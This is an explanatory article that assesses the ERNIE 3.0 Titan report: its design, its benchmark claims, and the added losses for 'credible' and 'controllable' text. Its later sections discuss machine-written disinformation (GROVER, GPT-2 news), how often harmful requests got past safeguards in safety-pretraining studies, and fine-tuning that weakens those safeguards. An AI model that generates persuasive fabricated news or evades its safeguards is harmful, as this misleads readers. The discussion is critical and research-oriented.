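# ERNIE 3.0 Titan: Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory's 2021 Report and Its Claims of Credible Generation

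## What is ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and what did its makers report?

ERNIE 3.0 Titan, or Titan for short, is a large Chinese language model, a program that learns to predict words by training on a great deal of text. It can write, answer questions and classify documents. The search company Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, presented it to the press on 8 December 2021 as PCL-BAIDU Wenxin. Later that month, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) described in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* how they had built the model and how it scored on 68 datasets. They also claimed that two additions to the training make the model's text "credible" and "controllable".

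### The makers and the field in 2021

ERNIE is a family of models from Baidu, a company headquartered in Beijing. Synced (2021) dates the first ERNIE model to April 2019, the second to July 2019 and the third, ERNIE 3.0, to July 2021. The name stands for Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration, and "knowledge" has remained Baidu's selling point. By the end of 2021, Baidu used ERNIE models in its search engine, news feed and smart speakers, according to Synced's *Peng Cheng Laboratory & Baidu Release PCL-BAIDU Wenxin* (2021). Robin Li, Baidu's founding chief executive, launched the chatbot ERNIE Bot in Beijing in March 2023, according to The China Project's *ChatGPT and China*.

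Peng Cheng Laboratory contributed computing power to the project. The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018, and its "Cloud Brain" computing system has helped both Huawei and Baidu train language models, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* by MERICS, a German institute that researches China. The US Commerce Department has since added the laboratory to its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations, because the department expects the laboratory's work to support military projects.

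Both institutions were responding to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had learned mostly from English, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's interface. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, gave those two facts as their reason for training a Chinese model of up to 200 billion parameters. Peng Cheng Laboratory helped develop that model, which appeared in April 2021. The computer maker Inspur followed in October with Yuan 1.0, at 245 billion. Parameter count was a weak guide to quality, though. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, point out that the PanGu team stopped training its largest model after only 40 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The much smaller ERNIE 3.0 had trained on 375 billion.

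### Pre-training, loss and zero-shot testing

A model's parameters are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output, and training adjusts them gradually. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model guesses hidden parts of ordinary text. Nobody needs to label the examples by hand because the hidden text serves as the correct answer.

The loss is a number that measures how bad the guesses are, and training tries to make it small. For a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, Zeng and colleagues write the goal as making this sum as large as possible:

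Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and θ stands for all the parameters. The minus sign in front turns the sum into a loss. With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Engineers can train the model on an additional loss to teach it something further, as Titan's makers did to try to make its text credible and controllable.

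Researchers can test a pre-trained model in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. Few-shot testing, as Titan's makers used it, does the same with only a handful of examples. In zero-shot testing, researchers leave the parameters unchanged and phrase the task as text. To classify a news item, for instance, they put each possible topic into a sentence like "This is the article about sports", add the item after it, and choose the topic that makes the item most probable. Zero-shot scores are usually lower, but they better reflect what the model learned in pre-training.

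### The design that Titan enlarges

Titan takes almost all of its architecture from ERNIE 3.0, a model with 10 billion parameters that Sun, Wang and colleagues published in July 2021 (*ERNIE 3.0*). The two papers share many authors. Sun, Wang and colleagues wanted one model that could both write and understand text, which earlier designs had treated separately. GPT-3 reads from left to right and predicts what comes next, which suits writing but gives weaker results after fine-tuning on understanding tasks. Google's BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, which suits understanding.

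ERNIE 3.0 has a large shared network at the bottom and two small networks on top. One of the small networks is for understanding and reads in both directions, while the other is for generation and reads only forwards. The team reasoned that both tasks need the same basic grasp of words and grammar but use it differently in the upper layers. They tested this on a small version of the model by comparing separate upper networks with a single shared one. The version with separate networks learned faster, and its lead grew during training. The design also lets a user with little hardware fine-tune a small upper network and leave the large one unchanged.

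The understanding side is trained to fill in missing phrases and names, put the shuffled pieces of a paragraph back in order, and classify two sentences as adjacent, non-adjacent but from the same document, or from different documents. The generation side is trained to predict the next word in long documents.

A further exercise on the understanding side brings in the knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of triples: one thing, a relation, another thing. Baidu's graph holds more than 50 million of them. The procedure runs as follows:

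1. Take an encyclopedia article and find the triples in which its title appears.
2. Keep those whose two things both occur in a single sentence of the article. A triple such as (Beijing, capital of, China) would go with a sentence that mentions both Beijing and China.
3. Hide either the relation in the triple or some words of the sentence, and have the model fill the gap.

The model has to work out the relation between the two things from the sentence, and it can draw on the triple to recover the words.

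Titan learns from the knowledge graph during training but does not look anything up in it when answering a question. Any facts it retains are stored in its parameters with everything else it learned, and it can recall them incorrectly. In the tests of factual questions, Titan received only the question, with no other evidence. China Daily's *The Key Technologies of Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model* (2023), an account of Baidu's later models, lists "retrieval enhancement", which connects the model to a search engine, as a separate technique from "knowledge enhancement".

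In the July paper, Sun and colleagues measured how much the graph helps by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. On two tests of naming the relation between two things in a sentence, a small ERNIE model scored 1.80 and 1.56 points higher with the graph exercise than without it. The gain is real but modest, and these tests are the kind of task closest to the exercise itself. The Titan report does not repeat the experiment at the larger size. The graph is also a tiny part of the training text, about 0.7 billion tokens out of some 540 billion, although the team repeated it ten times to give it more weight.

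### Size, data and hardware

Titan keeps the 48 layers of ERNIE 3.0's shared network but makes each one much bigger. The hidden size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, goes from 4,096 to 12,288. Sun and colleagues found that a larger hidden size would make one part of the model hard to load on a single machine with eight 32-gigabyte chips. They instead widened the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, to 16 times the hidden size. Multiplying out the dimensions gives roughly 232 billion parameters in these blocks, out of 260-odd billion in total. The two upper networks stay as small as they were.

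The team trained the model mainly on the corpus it had assembled for ERNIE 3.0, which contains 4 terabytes of Chinese text in 11 categories. These include web pages, material from Baidu's search services, questions and answers, novels, poetry, medicine, law, finance and the knowledge graph. The team added two datasets for its work on credible and controllable text.

Titan was trained on Nvidia V100 processors at Baidu and Huawei Ascend 910 processors at Peng Cheng Laboratory. The Ascend chips handled small layers inefficiently, which was a problem for the small upper networks that distinguish the ERNIE design. Dividing the work differently, with 22% more chips, roughly doubled the speed. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the training software and reports that it kept 91.7% of the ideal speed as processors and work increased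 in proportion, up to thousands of processors.

The total computation used to train Titan is less clear. Ding and Xiao write that training took an estimated 28 days on 2,048 V100 chips, but the Titan report gives that estimate for GPT-3, to illustrate how hard such training is. Sun and colleagues don't say how long Titan trained or how many tokens it had processed.

A model of this size is too expensive for most uses, so the team also trained five small "student" models, with 14 to 110 million parameters, to imitate Titan's attention patterns through a medium-sized intermediate model. The team trained them while Titan was still training, which avoided the separate run that this technique, called distillation, normally needs.

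### The headline results

Sun and colleagues' main claims are that Titan was the largest dense Chinese model at the time and that it beat the best earlier models on 68 datasets.

The claim about size covers only dense models, which use all their parameters on every input. A sparse model uses only some of them each time, so it can be much larger for the same amount of computation. Alibaba's sparse M6-10T had reached 10 trillion parameters that October. Titan was the largest dense Chinese model, and Ding and Xiao list it as such, but it was only about 6% larger than Yuan 1.0.

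The figure of 68 needs some unpacking. It is made up of 30 results after fine-tuning, 9 few-shot and 29 zero-shot, and a dataset that appears under two methods counts twice, as the authors openly state. All nine few-shot datasets come back in the zero-shot list, and so do seven of the fine-tuned ones, which leaves 52 different datasets. The gains over ERNIE 3.0 vary a great deal:

| Dataset and task | Method | ERNIE 3.0 | Titan |
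|---|---|---|---|
| NLPCC2014-SC: is a shopping review positive or negative? | Fine-tuned | 86.00 | 86.32 |
| CLUEWSC-FC: what does a pronoun refer to? | Few-shot | 82.48 | 85.66 |
| CHID: which idiom fits the gap? | Zero-shot | 77.78 | 86.21 |
| CMRC2017: which word from the passage fits the gap? | Zero-shot | 56.66 | 74.63 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. After fine-tuning, Titan often scores only a few tenths of a point higher than its predecessor, though it is 26 times the size. The two models tie on two zero-shot tests, AFQMC and CMRC2019, so the claim of 68 wins is strictly true only against other teams' models.

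Some of the large zero-shot gains surely reflect the larger model, but the testing also changed. On CHID, the researchers added a matching procedure that stops the model from using the same idiom for two gaps, and they report that this alone raised the score from 77.32 to 86.21. Without it, Titan would have scored slightly below ERNIE 3.0. On CMRC2017, ERNIE 3.0 was given only the text before the gap, while the format described for Titan also includes the text after it, which may explain part of the 18-point rise.

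Most of the models compared with Titan in the zero-shot tests were also far smaller. The comparison uses the 2.6- and 13-billion-parameter versions of PanGu-α rather than the 200-billion-parameter version, and includes the full-sized Yuan 1.0 on only five of the 29 datasets. Titan beats Yuan 1.0 on all five, by margins ranging from less than a point on news topics to nearly five points on WebQA, a set of general questions. GPT-3 appears once, on factual questions in English translation, and scores 14.76 against Titan's 22.84.

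Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory tested Titan before its pre-training had finished. They called it "insufficiently pre-trained" and expected it to improve, but did not state how far training had progressed. The reported scores therefore describe an intermediate version of the model.

The report's other claim is that Titan can generate credible and controllable text. Sun and colleagues define credible text as coherent, clear and true, among other things, and controllable text as following the genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length that the user chooses. The claim appears in the abstract, next to the one about the 68 datasets. Section 3.2.3 defines the two added losses, and section 3.3 describes the data for them. The evidence is brief and comes much later, with human ratings and sample outputs in section 6.4.3 and an analysis of each addition in section 6.6.

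## How was the training for credible and controllable text meant to work?

Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory added two losses to Titan's training, one meant to make its text credible and the other to make it controllable. For credibility, the model was trained to distinguish paragraphs written by people from paragraphs generated by ERNIE 3.0. For control, it was trained to predict a text from a short description of it. The first loss produces a classifier that can filter finished text, while the second affects how the model generates text.

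### Telling human text from generated text

Sun and colleagues call the first addition the self-supervised adversarial loss. They sampled 2 million natural paragraphs from the training corpus and made machine-written counterparts in three steps:

1. Take the first one to three sentences of a paragraph, choosing the number at random.
2. Let ERNIE 3.0 write the rest, up to a fixed maximum length.
3. If the text hits that limit in mid-sentence, delete the unfinished sentence.

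The task is self-supervised because the team already knows which paragraphs are machine-generated. The shared opening is sensible because it starts both versions on the same subject. Topic then does little to distinguish them, and the classifier has to rely on how the text continues.

Titan represents the whole paragraph by the vector h that it computes for one special token. From h it then estimates the probability that the paragraph is original. The loss is

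L = −Σ log P(yₙ | hₙ; θ)

where yₙ is the correct label of the nth paragraph, original or generated, and θ again stands for the model's parameters.

After training, the classifier would score several candidate texts written by Titan, and the user would see the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues call this a credibility ranker and expect it to filter out texts with repeated words, clumsy sentences and contradictions, though they do not test it in that role. The filtering matters because Titan only reads text during this part of training, so the loss does not directly penalise Titan's own bad writing. Learning to spot ERNIE 3.0's text might improve the shared network a little, but most of the promised credibility depends on running the ranker whenever someone uses the model.

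The idea came from GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used the same method, adding a special token to the end of each article and a small layer that uses the token's vector to classify the article as human- or machine-written. After training on 5,000 articles of each kind, the largest GROVER identified its own articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best detectors built on other models. Zellers and colleagues could treat "machine-written" as a stand-in for "fake" because their imagined adversary used the generator only for disinformation. Titan's makers needed the same label to stand for "poor" among candidates that were all machine-written.

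The term "adversarial" applies only loosely to this training, which is ordinary classification with two labels. In a generative adversarial network, the best-known use of the term, a generator and a classifier train against each other, and the generator improves by learning to fool the classifier. Here, ERNIE 3.0 generated the paragraphs but never learned from the classifier's output, and Titan isn't rewarded for fooling a classifier either.

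### What the classifier can learn

A short calculation shows what the best possible classifier would measure. Suppose that each human paragraph has one generated counterpart, as the description of the data implies. For a given text, let p_human be the probability that it turns up among the human paragraphs and p_generated the probability that it turns up among ERNIE 3.0's. If the classifier gives the text a score s for being original, the text's average contribution to the loss is proportional to

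−p_human log s − p_generated log(1 − s)

This is smallest when

s = p_human / (p_human + p_generated)

Truth does not appear in the formula. The ideal score measures how typical a text is of people as opposed to ERNIE 3.0.

If people write a popular misconception three times as often as the generator does, the misconception's ideal score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A true statement that the generator writes three times as often as people do scores 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Given these two candidates, a perfectly trained ranker would output the misconception. The team also did not select the human paragraphs for accuracy. The corpus includes novels, poems and web pages, and every paragraph from it counts as "original" whether or not it is true.

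The score helps with accuracy when the generator makes an error that people rarely make. If ERNIE 3.0 gives a wrong date for a battle ten times as often as human writers do, the wrong date scores 1/11, or about 0.09. Contradictions also score low, since people seldom contradict themselves within a paragraph. Language models in 2021 often made mistakes like these, so it was reasonable to expect the approach to reduce obvious nonsense. It is much weaker against errors that the generator learned from people. If both repeat a myth equally often, the myth gets a neutral score of 0.5.

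The classifier can also lower its loss by using clues that no reader would care about. Zellers and colleagues give an example from nucleus sampling, which restricts the generator's choice of each word to the most probable ones, say those that together make up 96% of the probability. People occasionally use words outside that set. By the researchers' formula, a human text of 100 tokens would stay within it only about 1.7% of the time (0.96 to the power of 100), while generated text always does. A classifier can therefore identify machine text by its lack of improbable words. Sun and colleagues do not say how they sampled from ERNIE 3.0 for this dataset, so it is hard to know how much such clues mattered.

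Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested directly whether a classifier of this kind can pick up truth. They had GROVER answer questions about CNN articles. In a story about Argentina's grain tax, for instance, it named an opponent of the president as the person who had appealed for dialogue, when it was the president herself. The researchers then trained the largest GROVER classifier on several tasks:

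| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tell GROVER's answers from human answers | 83% |
| Tell GROVER's true answers from its false ones | 71% |
| Spot a news article with one negation deleted and another inserted | 53% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The 71% is partly due to false answers tending to be longer, and the figure fell to 62% on short answers. A volunteer who could look things up did much better than one who could not, scoring 0.84 against 0.68 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

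These results count against Titan's ranker, because Schuster and colleagues trained their classifier on examples labelled true and false, and the ranker had none. The results may not apply to Titan, mainly because it is more than 170 times as large as GROVER, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Titan has probably stored many more facts and could recognise more false statements. But this loss would train it to use those facts only where falsehood and machine authorship coincide.

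### Judging a larger model's text

The classifier learned from the mistakes of a 10-billion-parameter model but was meant to rank the output of a 260-billion-parameter one. Larger models generally produce text that is harder to tell from human text, and several teams have measured how well detectors work as the generator gets larger.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, trained detectors on text from one size and tested them on text from the others. With nucleus sampling throughout, a detector trained on text from the smallest model (124 million parameters) scored 99.3% on that model's text, then 96.6%, 90.9% and 79.3% as the generator grew to 1.5 billion parameters. A detector trained on the largest model's text transferred well, scoring 96.0% on that model's text and 96.9% on the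 smallest model's. Changing the sampling method lowered scores further. In one combination, a detector trained on the smallest model's text scored 50.2% on the largest model's, no better than chance.

Zellers and colleagues saw a similar loss with GROVER. Detection accuracy was around 78% when they had 16 to 256 examples from the largest version and filled the rest of the training set with text from a version about a quarter of its size, compared with 92% when the full set came from the largest. In *From Text to Source*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023) extended the comparison to about 50 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Larger generators were harder to detect, especially for detectors trained on text from smaller ones. Antoun and colleagues suggest using detectability as a measure of a model's quality, an idea close to the one behind the credibility ranker.

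Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. On news text from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, a detector trained on text from the 7-billion version did about one percentage point better than one trained on text from the 13-billion version itself. They conjecture that the smaller model makes similar mistakes in greater variety. However, none of their detectors worked on every generator.

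The findings are consistent with each other if the size gap between the two models matters. Where Pu and colleagues knew the sizes of both models, the larger was only about twice as big. The GPT-2 detector lost 20 points over a twelvefold gap, and Titan is 26 times the size of ERNIE 3.0. Titan's classifier did have an advantage, because detectors tend to transfer better within a model family, and Titan and ERNIE 3.0 share a design and most of their training text. Some loss still seems likely, but we can't estimate how much from the GPT-2 figures, because those models were far smaller and generated English text.

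Titan's size may also have made the training task too easy. In the GROVER experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter detector scored 99.8% against a generator with 124 million parameters, but 91.6% against one of its own size. Titan was trained to detect text from a much smaller model and would then have had to judge text from a model as large as itself.

More recent detectors often transfer well between models. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports substantial transfer among several GPT models when the task is always essay writing. A change in the kind of text is a bigger obstacle. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers and tested on text from five open models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. On the same collection of questions used in training, one detector scored between 0.976 and 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.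 On a different collection, another fell to between 0.499 and 0.607. This is a problem for Titan too, because its classifier was trained on continuations of existing paragraphs, while its users might want dialogue, recipes or answers to questions.

All of these experiments measure how well a detector separates human text from machine text, but a ranker has to order several machine texts by quality. A classifier could be excellent at the first task and poor at the second. If it scores all of Titan's candidates as almost certainly machine-written, their order may depend on tiny score differences that have little to do with quality.

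### Writing to a description

The second addition, the controllable language modeling loss, is ordinary next-token prediction with a description d placed before the text. Half of the time, the model trains on the ordinary loss, without the description. The other half of the time, it can use the description as well:

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, d; θ)

Suppose Titan gives a footballer's name a probability of 0.01 without a description, and 0.5 when the description lists the name as a keyword. The token's contribution to the loss then falls from 4.6 to 0.7. Training on many such texts strengthens the link between description and text in the model. A user can then supply only a description and have the model write a matching text.

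The description can contain five attributes, and most of the labels come from other models:

| Attribute | Source of the label | Form in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | The part of the corpus that holds the text, such as law, novels or web pages | Up to 64 soft prompts |
| Topic | A classifier with 26 topics, such as sports, cars or education | Words |
| Keywords | A model that extracts key terms from the title and content | Words |
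| Sentiment | A classifier that chooses positive, negative or neutral | One word |
| Length | A count of the tokens in the text | "About" and a number |

A soft prompt is a learned vector that takes the place of a word. Training adjusts it along with the rest of the model until it captures what the texts of a genre have in common. The number of soft prompts varies at random from one training text to the next.

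Sun and colleagues illustrate the format with a news item about the football manager Frank Lampard. The input begins with the soft prompts for news. Four attributes follow, each between its own pair of markers: the topic "Sports", the keywords "Lampard, Chelsea, UCL" (UCL is the Champions League), the sentiment "Positive" and the length "About 85 words". The article comes next and opens with Lampard speaking about Chelsea. Oddly, news is not among the 11 genres that the team lists for the dataset.

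To keep the model from relying too heavily on these descriptions, the team left out all or part of them at random. Under the loss definition, the whole description is dropped with a probability of 0.5, and under the account of the data, each attribute also has a 0.5 chance of being absent. This teaches the model to write with any combination of attributes, or none. Sun and colleagues do not say how the two rules interact. If they are independent, a given attribute reaches the model in only a quarter of the samples, all five appear together in one sample out of 64, and slightly more than half of the samples have no description.

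GROVER had used the same technique. It generated articles from a web domain, date, author and headline, and its training left out each of these 10% of the time and all of them together 35% of the time. Its results also show that such descriptions are useful. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points when GROVER was given them.

This half of Titan's training most closely resembles that of CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) placed a control code at the start of every training sequence, with no random omission. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL wrote a frightening scene under the horror code and a satisfied customer's comment under the reviews code. CTRL had around 50 such codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019).

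CTRL's codes came from information already attached to the text, such as the website it appeared on or the star rating of a review. This information is easy to collect and fairly reliable, but it limits the choice of codes, because some texts, such as novels, don't come with a star rating. Titan's makers ran classifiers over the corpus instead, so they could attach a sentiment or a topic to any text in any genre. But Titan also learns the classifiers' errors. If the sentiment classifier mistakes sarcasm for praise, Titan learns to associate sarcasm with the label "Positive".

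None of the five attributes concerns harm, toxicity or truth, so controllable text is not necessarily safe. Sentiment is a poor substitute for safety because an advertisement for a fake cancer cure can be positive in tone. Sun and colleagues describe the dataset as easy to extend with further attributes, and a toxicity label would have fitted the same format if the team had a classifier to supply it. A truth label would be much harder to produce, since a person or a system would have to check the facts in each text.

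Control over genre, topic and keywords helps users write whatever they want. Zellers and colleagues built that kind of control into GROVER because they expected propagandists to want it. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", GROVER could write the rest of the article.

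## Does the report show that the text was more credible, or safer?

Sun and colleagues' main evidence for credible generation is that human raters scored Titan's text higher than ERNIE 3.0's for coherence, fluency and accuracy. But Titan is 26 times the size of ERNIE 3.0, and no experiment shows how much of the improvement came from the added losses. The team did not test whether the text was safe.

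### The human ratings

The team collected 467 prompts by hand for 13 tasks, such as answering questions, holding a conversation, writing recipes and summarising news. Annotators scored each output from 0 to 2 for coherence (whether the text fits the prompt) and fluency (whether it reads naturally and doesn't contradict itself). On four tasks they also scored accuracy, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The three measures correspond fairly well to the team's definition of credible text as coherent, clear and true.

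Titan averaged higher than ERNIE 3.0 for coherence (1.69 against 1.56), fluency (1.53 against 1.26) and accuracy (1.09 against 0.88). It was more fluent on all 13 tasks and more coherent on ten, but less coherent on poetry and both kinds of dialogue. About a quarter of the gain in average fluency comes from single-turn dialogue, where ERNIE 3.0 scored 0.58 and Titan scored 1.46.

Accuracy matters most for the claim about truth, and it rests on 118 cases:

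| Task | Cases | ERNIE 3.0, accuracy | Titan, accuracy | Titan, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 30 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.77 |
| Reasoning | 30 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 1.93 |
| Explaining a term | 30 | 1.33 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
| Finding the word for a description | 28 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

Multiplying the averages by the number of cases gives Titan 128 of 236 possible points for accuracy and ERNIE 3.0 104. On factual questions, Titan scored 39 points and ERNIE 3.0 scored 31. With only 30 questions, that difference could be luck, although Titan was also ahead on the other three tasks. Its 39 points mean that it answered between 9 and 19 of the 30 questions fully correctly, depending on how many answers were partly right.

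Titan's reasoning scores are more worrying. Its 30 answers averaged 1.93 out of 2 for fluency but only 0.37 for accuracy. They earned 11 of 60 possible accuracy points, so at most five were fully correct. A reader who judged them by how well they read would usually be misled. ERNIE 3.0 had the same problem, averaging 1.60 for fluency and 0.23 for accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also compared Titan with GPT-3 on 346 of the cases, leaving out those that need knowledge of Chinese history, geography or culture. Titan averaged 1.66, 1.50 and 1.09 for coherence, fluency and accuracy, compared with 1.07, 0.92 and 0.72 for GPT-3. The two models were close on facts and reasoning, with Titan earning 17 points to GPT-3's 15 on the 11 factual questions, and 11 to 9 on reasoning. Most of the accuracy gap comes from the two vocabulary tasks. The team had translated questions into English for GPT-3 in an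 earlier benchmark, but does not say whether it did so here. If the prompts stayed in Chinese, GPT-3 was at a clear disadvantage.

### How reliable the ratings are

Sun and colleagues do not say how many annotators there were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written each text. Annotators who know which model is new may score it generously.

The two models may also have been rated at different times. ERNIE 3.0's results on nine of the 13 tasks, including all four with accuracy scores, are identical to those Sun and colleagues published in July. The team probably reused those results, in which case annotators scored Titan's answers months later, perhaps by a slightly different standard.

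The tables also contain some errors. CPM-1, an older Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters, has the same three scores on factual questions as ERNIE 3.0 (1.67, 1.50 and 1.03). With those scores, CPM-1's accuracy should average 0.52, but the printed average is 0.38, which would require a factual score of about 0.48. The duplicate row was already in the July paper, where the printed accuracy average was 0.52. It looks like a copying error that predates Titan, and it makes CPM-1 look better than it should. Titan's own scores for news summaries also differ slightly between the two comparisons (1.52 and 1.34 in one, 1.57 and 1.32 in the other), though both cover the same 29 cases. These problems would not eliminate Titan's lead, but small differences in these tables are weak evidence.

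### Whether the added losses helped

Even if the ratings are sound, they compare two models that differ in several ways. Titan has far more parameters, and larger models usually write better and recall more facts without any special loss. To isolate the effect of each loss, the team would have needed to train the same model with and without it and have people rate the output. Doing so with 260 billion parameters would have been extremely expensive, but a smaller model would have given some indication.

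The credibility ranker would have been much easier to test. The team could have sampled eight answers to each of the 118 prompts with accuracy scores, then compared the answer the ranker scored highest with one chosen at random. This would have required more generation and rating, but no further training. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison.

The raters probably judged text that Titan produced without its ranker, so their ratings give almost no evidence about the ranker's effect. In the section on zero-shot tests, which includes the human evaluation, Sun and colleagues write that they used "top-1 sampling" for all generation tasks. This method always takes the most probable next token, so it produces only one text for each prompt and there are no alternatives to rank.

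The adversarial loss might still have improved Titan's writing indirectly, by improving the shared network, and one of the team's experiments offers some support for this. The team trained two 12-layer models, one with the original ERNIE 3.0 tasks and one with the adversarial loss added. The second became better at filling in hidden words after fewer training steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that telling human from generated text helps a model learn what natural sentences look like. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only how well a small model predicts missing words. It didn't test whether the model's own text was more accurate, or whether the benefit would hold in a model thousands of times larger.

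The evidence for the controllable language modeling loss is more direct but mostly anecdotal. The team prints ten sample outputs. Given the keywords "Beijing" and "Winter", Titan writes about a creaking windmill when the soft prompts specify a novel, and recommends instant-boiled mutton when they specify questions and answers. In another sample, the topic is horoscopes and Titan predicts that Libras will do well financially at the end of December, which shows that text can follow an instruction perfectly without being true.

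The samples cover genre, topic and keywords, but Sun and colleagues don't count how often the output matches the settings. They tested length separately and plot a positive correlation between the number of tokens requested and the number produced. They also noticed that requests for very short texts tended to produce sentences like those built from the knowledge graph, such as "The capital of China is Beijing", while longer requests produced novels and web text, so the length setting partly changes the genre too. They present no test of the sentiment setting.

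The genre prompts changed Titan's score on one benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Titan scored 51.70% with the soft prompts for novels, 49.87% with those for web pages and 49.4% with those for questions and answers. These differences show that the model responds to the prompts, but the benchmark tests understanding rather than writing.

### No tests for harm

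Sun and colleagues did not test Titan for toxicity, social bias, misuse or the ability to refuse a request. Their report uses the word "bias" in technical senses, such as a model's preference for labels that are common in its training text. The team knew of the wider problem, since they had noted in July that tests of GPT-3 revealed biases and privacy issues.

Text that is more credible in their sense can be less safe. As an example of progress in credible text generation, Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which 72% of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. They call the result "promising". The experiment comes from a 2020 study by Sarah Kreps, R. Miles McCain and Miles Brundage, which examined machine-written text as a tool of misinformation. In that study, a high score for GPT-2 means that readers believed a fabricated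 story. Someone worried about propaganda would want such text to be less convincing, or at least easier to detect.

Other developers were already testing for harm. Titan's makers cite DeepMind's report on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, which was published the same month. In that report, *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) measured the toxicity of Gopher's text and looked for gender stereotypes about occupations, among other biases. Their larger models tended to respond to toxic prompts with more toxic text than their smaller ones. Titan is close to Gopher in size, so there was good reason to check it for the same tendency.

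A test also existed for the ranker's main weakness, errors that a model learns from people. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite a model to repeat a common human misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The questions were in English, but Titan's team, which had collected 467 prompts by hand, could have written or translated a few dozen. The 30 factual questions in Titan's evaluation are useful, but a model can do well on ordinary facts and still repeat popular myths.

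### What labels can do when they concern harm

Later researchers did add labels for harm to pre-training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with small models of 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. In one experiment, they used a toxicity classifier to put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of every sentence in the training text. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, but also learned which marker went with them. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker.

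Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same amount of text without markers. The researchers used the same classifier to label the training data and to score the results, so some of this thirteenfold reduction may reflect the classifier's quirks. Labelling each sentence also worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which counts against a design like Titan's that uses one description for an entire text.

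Labelling text throughout training worked better than starting late. In a similar experiment on personal information, where a lower score is better, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. However, when Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that provoke bad output, the scores kept rising over all ten rounds, so the markers reduced the risk but did not remove it. Another risk is that anyone who can choose the marker can also ask for "bad" text.

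In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a harm label in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a special tag at random positions in unsafe passages, up to 5% of the length, so that the model learned to predict the tag when content became harmful. Their search procedure then works as follows:

1. Extend several candidate texts by one token.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that the harm tag would come next.
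3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities, keep the most likely texts among the rest, and repeat.

This resembles Titan's credibility ranker, since the model evaluates candidates and discards some. But the label concerns harm instead of authorship, and the filtering happens during generation.

Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful training passages with explanations of the danger, and added examples of refusals and moral education. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, because even innocent training can weaken a model's safeguards, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

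| Training | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The full method, including the tag and the search | 8.4% |

Removing all unsafe text made the results worse, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise it. Timing also mattered, as the success rate was about 8% when the tag was in the pre-training data and about 30% when it appeared only in later instruction training. Unlike Titan's makers, the researchers changed the data step by step, which shows roughly what each addition contributed.

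Starting later can work better, though. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token training run. With the tag-based search, models were mostly safest when the measures began at the start, but with ordinary generation, starting after 20% or 60% often worked better. Models given the measures later were also trained on fewer safety examples, so timing was not the only difference between them.

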